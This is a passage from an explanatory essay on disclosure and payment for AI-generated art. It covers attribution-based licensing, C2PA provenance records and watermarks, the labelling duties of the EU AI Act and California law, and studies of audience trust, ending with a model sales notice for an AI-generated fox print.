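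STIM says it shares the fee for training equally among all the works in the licence, and intends to distribute the fee for generated music according to each work's measured influence. Where the measurements aren't reliable enough, it will base payments on how the service used the works in training. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly reports so that it can evaluate the technology. This arrangement is sensible given what Zhang and colleagues found, because part of each payment doesn't depend on a doubtful score.

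STIM's licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the ‘world’s first AI license for music’*. Neutrality became harder to guarantee in June 2026, when Warner Music Group announced that it was buying Sureel, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports. Warner would gain from any attribution method that favoured its own large catalogue. Nothing suggests that Warner has interfered, but a songwriter with another company could fairly ask for an independent audit. Zhang and colleagues also recommend outside oversight, because anyone whose income depends on attribution scores has a motive to manipulate them.

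Beatoven.ai promises ongoing royalties to the artists and rights holders whose music trained its model, Maestro. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Beatoven.ai launches ‘fully licensed’ music AI model*, the company Musical AI works out which licensed songs contributed to each track Maestro generates. Musical AI is also developing tools for SOCAN, a Canadian rights society. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes opt-in consent, attribution and reporting, with payment to come later.

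The scheme for news is simpler because it pays for documents the system looks up. Wührl and colleagues describe an agreement between ProRata, which runs a service that answers questions from news articles, and an organisation that represents 99 per cent of Danish news companies. The terms are private, but on its website ProRata promises its content partners 50 per cent of revenue. The publishers decide which articles ProRata may use.

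Payments to a publisher or record label may not reach the person who did the work. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings by its members for AI use without paying or crediting the musicians. Planet Money reports that both companies have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that their agreement with the union doesn't cover AI payments. If the companies are right, a drummer might get nothing even if a perfect method traced a song to their recording.

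## What buyers and audiences should be told

The print seller and her AI provider could both disclose much more than they do, though nobody can yet tell her whose drawings shaped her fox picture. Before she pays, the provider could explain what rights come with the plan and where the training works came from. It could also warn her when a picture closely follows somebody's drawing. She can tell her customers that she made the fox with AI.

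These three kinds of transparency serve different purposes. A buyer needs the explanation to choose well between services. The warning mainly protects the illustrator, whom the buyer might otherwise harm unknowingly. The buyer's customers need the truth about the print because its appearance may mislead them.

### What each person needs to know

Suppose the seller is choosing between two image services at $20 a month. One company licensed every picture it trained on, and the other collected pictures from the open web. If she cares how companies treat artists, this may decide which she chooses, but only if she learns about it before she pays. She also needs to know whether she may sell what she makes, whether she keeps that right after cancelling, and who pays if an illustrator sues. The terms cover some of this, but they are too long for most people to read. Half a page at the checkout would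 serve her better. It needn't list the millions of works used in training, because most buyers would learn enough about them from a sentence such as "We collected our training pictures from public websites without asking the artists."

A warning about a close match has to come later, since nobody knows in advance what the model will produce. Suppose the fox's torn ear and the paw over the side of the boat come almost line for line from a drawing in the training data. The provider, unlike the seller, could search for that drawing. A warning would let the seller discard the picture or write to the illustrator before paying for fifty prints. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can already show programmers when a suggestion matches public code and which licence applies.

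If a service flagged every picture of a sleeping fox, users would soon ignore the warnings, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a picture is safe. Providers also have a motive not to search thoroughly, because every match they report is evidence that their model copied something. Even when chatbots look up documents, they don't always name them. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, cites a finding that leading chatbots with web search gave no attribution in more than 30 per cent of their responses.

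The seller's duty to her customers depends on what they would otherwise believe. A print that looks like a watercolour can mislead a buyer into thinking she painted the fox, even if she never says so. A customer buying a mug with a cartoon cat on it may not care who drew the cat, but telling him takes almost no effort. Using a licensed model wouldn't remove this duty.

### How a signed record works

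Customers who buy a digital file may be able to check its origin for themselves. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. The public usually meets it under the name Content Credentials. When an image service that uses the standard makes the fox, its software does the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
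2. It writes statements about the file, such as the name of the program, the date and the fact that a generative model made the picture.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is, which is usually the software company's and not the user's.
4. It attaches the whole package, called a manifest, to the file.

If the seller then paints a harbour behind the fox in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. The new manifest lists the earlier picture as an ingredient, keeps that picture's manifest, describes the edit, and has its own hash and signature. A buyer who opens the finished file can trace the steps back to the generated fox.

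To check the record, the buyer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also tests the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted signers. If somebody has altered the picture with a program that doesn't update the record, the two hashes differ and the check fails.

A successful check proves that a particular company signed these statements and that nobody has changed them or the picture since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. Someone could display the generated fox on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The new picture might then have a valid record that describes it as a photograph and doesn't mention AI.

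A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that software adds to the picture itself. It is too faint for people to see, but a matching detector can find it. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot, which loses an attached manifest. Heavy editing can still make the watermark undetectable. A watermark holds far less information than a manifest, but it can include a reference number for finding a stored copy of a lost manifest.

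These signals often fail to reach the audience. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded files carrying standard signals that AI had made them. The platforms labelled only 61 per cent of the files and commonly removed the signals, so a missing label doesn't show that a picture is free of AI. The technology helps even less at the market stall, where buyers depend on the seller to tell them, because a sheet of paper has no manifest and few customers will scan a print for a watermark.

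### What it would take to name the training works

Suppose the illustrator at the next table buys the digital version of the fox, finds its manifest intact, and gets a positive result from the watermark detector. He now knows which service made the picture and when, but not whether the company trained its model on his drawings. If the seller had uploaded one of them with her prompt, the manifest might list it as an ingredient, but it wouldn't list the works used to train the model.

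To connect the two kinds of information, a provider could record where each work in its training data came from and on what terms, and give the complete collection an identifying number. It would then publish a signed record for each version of the model, stating which collection that version was trained on, and name the exact version in every output's manifest. The list of works could stay on the provider's website, so the file would need only a link.

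The illustrator would then know whether his drawings were in the training data, but not whether they influenced this fox. For that, the provider would have to add an estimate of their influence, which would be uncertain. A signature could make a rough guess look official, so the record should state the method and its margin of error. Someone outside the company would also need to inspect the training data, because the company could sign an incomplete list. Some artists would object to having their names publicly linked to pictures they dislike, so they should be able to check privately.

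A much simpler version is already possible if a file's manifest names the model and the developer has published a summary of its training data. A buyer who reads the two together may learn whether the developer used licensed pictures, though not whether it used the work of an illustrator with a small website.

### Who must tell whom under the law

The European Union and California have both passed laws on marking AI content and on describing training data. In outline, they require the following:

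| Law | Who must act | Whom it informs | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | The person using the system | That she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Anyone who checks the content | That AI made or altered it, through a machine-readable mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations using AI professionally | The audience | That AI made or altered a deepfake, or certain texts on matters of public interest |
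| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Developers of general-purpose models | The public | A summary of the training content |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Anyone who checks an image, video or recording | That the provider's system made it |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | Developers of generative systems | The public | A summary of the training datasets |

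None of these provisions requires a provider to warn a user that her picture closely matches someone's drawing.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their outputs, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* attributes this delay to the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The delay covered only the marking duty, so professional users have had to label deepfakes since August. They don't have to label content they generated earlier, though the Commission encourages it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

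The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers may mark AI-generated content with watermarks, signed records or other methods, as long as people also have a way to detect the marks. Providers don't have to keep a full history of each file. The marks concern how somebody made the content, not who made it. Computer code and ordinary edits, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye, don't need a mark, but adding or removing a person in a way that changes a photograph's meaning does.

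The labelling duty does not cover purely personal use, which leaves a large gap because a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media is exempt. But the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a woman with a weekly stall in Lyon would be covered. A stallholder in Boston would be covered only if she expected people in the EU to see her pictures, for example because she posted them on a public website.

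The woman in Lyon must label her picture of a fox only if it is a deepfake. Under the Act, a deepfake can show an animal or object that could plausibly exist, if people would wrongly take the picture for authentic. A lifelike fox that passes for a wildlife photograph probably qualifies, but one that looks like a watercolour is harder to classify. The Commission says a deepfake can imitate an artwork, and it links authenticity to how a thing was made, which suggests the watercolour needs a label. But it also says an AI-generated cartoon of a historical picture is not a deepfake. If her picture is a deepfake, it may qualify for a lighter rule for evidently artistic work, which would let her put the notice beside the print instead of on the picture.

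She should tell customers in any case, because EU consumer law separately bans traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, and a customer could reasonably think those include whether a person painted the picture. The same law could help the seller when she buys the image service. The guidelines say that providers may have to disclose before a sale that a service runs on AI. They don't say whether providers must also disclose where the training works came from, but a company that falsely advertised its model as licensed would clearly risk breaking the law.

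**Texts.** The labelling duty for text covers only published writing that informs the public about matters of public interest. An unreviewed AI-written book on climate change needs a label, but a fantasy novel doesn't. The man who publishes a chatbot's crime novel under his own name can deceive his readers without breaking this rule. An article on public affairs also needs no label if a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as proper review, and the exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance afterwards.

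**The code of practice.** A voluntary code sets out practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply, while others have to prove it in another way and may face more questions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) mentions a set of "AI-generated" icons that the Commission has proposed. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines, which it said would apply once it had adopted them in all the EU's languages.

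**Training summaries in the EU.** Under Article 53, developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they used for training. The Commission's template requires them to name large datasets and the websites from which they collected the most material, but not individual works. The illustrator might find Instagram on the list and still not know whether the developer collected work from his account. His own website would probably be too small to appear. Kochetkov points out that this summary is the only routine way for people to learn whether a company respected their refusal. He examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from the EU, the United States and elsewhere, and found that none creates a general duty to acknowledge to authors that a company trained on their work. He chose and coded the documents himself, but he is unlikely to have missed a duty of that kind.

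**California.** The AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound, but not text. Large providers must put a hidden mark in what their systems make, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking files. Legislators moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The Act does not require someone who sells prints to label them. Under AB 2013, developers must publish a general description of their training datasets on their websites, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. This is close to what a buyer needs before paying, but she has to know the page exists and look for it.

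### When people think disclosure is necessary

Writers are best placed to disclose their use of AI, but they may be the least inclined to think it matters. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people in the United States to each imagine one situation in which they were either the writer or the reader of an AI-assisted text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI.

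Writers had 79.7 per cent lower odds than readers of wanting disclosure. For example, if 80 per cent of readers wanted it (odds of 4 to 1), the odds for writers would be about 0.8 to 1, or about 45 per cent.

That figure applies when the writer let the AI take the lead. When the writer steered it towards a definite goal, readers' odds of wanting disclosure were about 71 per cent lower, and writers were slightly more willing to disclose. On the researchers' numbers, this almost eliminates the gap between readers and writers.

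Using the AI's text with few changes also raised the odds that people wanted disclosure, by a factor of about 2.6. The odds roughly halved if the writer could have produced something similar without AI. The writer's effort and the text's purpose made no significant difference. These were opinions about imaginary writing, so they may not apply exactly to pictures. But the seller's fox meets every condition that made people want disclosure. She typed one sentence, used the result as it came, and couldn't have painted it herself. She shouldn't rely on her feeling that the customer doesn't need to know.

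### Detailed credits in a social media feed

LeeYouk tested a more informative alternative to a plain AI label. In its experimental feed, people posting a picture could say which AI techniques they had used and why, attach the original, and mark the areas AI had changed. Viewers could open this history or blur the altered areas. Fifteen creators each posted three pictures about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and fifteen other people viewed nine posts.

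The viewers appreciated the explanations but did not become much more willing to believe the pictures. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their comfort with the disclosure for an AI-generated image of a world leader at 3.53, but their trust in the image's authenticity at only 1.73. At the end, they rated the credibility of a fully generated example at 1.53, a partly generated one at 2.33 and one made without AI at 4.27. The pictures showed different things, so AI use may not explain all of the difference. Still, disclosure ought to work roughly this way, because viewers who learn that nobody photographed an event should be less confident that it happened.

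The creators found detailed disclosure difficult, and having more fields to fill in gave them more chances to make mistakes. Nine of the fifteen described a fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike as a simulated scene, but two called it a visual enhancement and one chose "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound. Nine creators attached a source picture to another image that had no original. Posting all three pictures took a median of about 17 minutes, and eight creators said this level of disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future.

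An automatic detector checked the creators' disclosures but could not replace them. In a separate test on 400 images, it caught 73 per cent of the fully generated ones and only 35 per cent of those partly edited by AI. It also wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the real images, an error that could cost an honest illustrator money.

### Whether labels do more harm than good

The most serious objection to labels is that they penalize honesty. LeeYouk cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was required. One viewer in LeeYouk's own study said of AI content, "I inherently trust it less, even if it's proactively disclosed".

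Suppose two people at a market sell similar AI-generated prints for $20 each. The one whose sign discloses the AI use sells thirty, and the one who keeps quiet sells forty-five. The first seller earns $300 less, but if her rival's extra customers bought because they thought somebody had painted the picture, he had no right to that money. The organiser can fix this by requiring a sign at every table, so that nobody gains by hiding the AI use. Staying silent is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that AI use lowered trust more when somebody else exposed it than when the user disclosed it.

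Labels are unfair when they make people believe something false. Altay and Gilardi, whom LeeYouk also cites, linked readers' scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done everything. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit the page, but didn't disclose it for fear that readers would think the whole post was AI and scroll past. Another described an artist who faced a backlash over an animation in which AI had only adjusted the colours. Using the same label for that animation and the one-sentence fox gives people very little information about either.

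Creators should say what the AI did, in ordinary words. "I drew this, and used AI to adjust the colours" is nearly as quick to read as "AI-assisted", and doesn't require them to choose from a list of techniques. Trivial uses need no notice. A photographer who uses AI to remove a speck of dust isn't misleading anyone who buys the print.

Many people won't read a notice, particularly a long one. In LeeYouk's experiment, a checklist told viewers to open the credit history, so the results don't show how many would have opened it while scrolling on their own. The Commission's guidelines reject notices that people can easily miss, including those inside terms of use. A few large words beside the price will reach most customers, and the seller can put the details underneath for those who want them. A longer notice can also put people off. In one study LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures led news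 readers to check more sources, but also reduced their trust and subscriptions.

Labels can also affect how people see anything that lacks one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. Similarly, if the seller at the stall labels ten generated prints but forgets the eleventh, customers might be more likely to think somebody painted it than if she had labelled none, so once she starts labelling, she needs to label every generated print.

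### A notice for the fox

The seller's notice should begin with the fact most likely to change a customer's mind, in letters large enough to read without picking up the print. "Digital art" would be true but evasive, because the term also covers pictures drawn by hand on a tablet. "Limited edition" would be risky because, although she can promise to print only fifty, she probably can't stop another vendor from copying the picture. A customer who pays extra for rarity should know that.

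She shouldn't call the picture ethically made unless she knows how the company obtained the works it trained its model on. If she named an artist in her prompt or uploaded someone's drawing, she should add that to the notice. If she later paints the harbour into the picture herself, she can take credit for that just as plainly. A copy of the notice on the back of each print would also inform anyone given one as a present.

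> **AI-generated picture.** *Fox Asleep in a Fishing Boat.* Print, $20. I made this with [name of service], an AI image generator. I wrote a one-sentence description and chose this picture from several results. Nobody painted or photographed it. The system learned from other people's pictures. I don't know whose work shaped this one, or whether those artists agreed. I have printed fifty copies. Other people may be able to make or sell similar pictures, or copies of this one. Please ask me if you'd like to know more before you buy.
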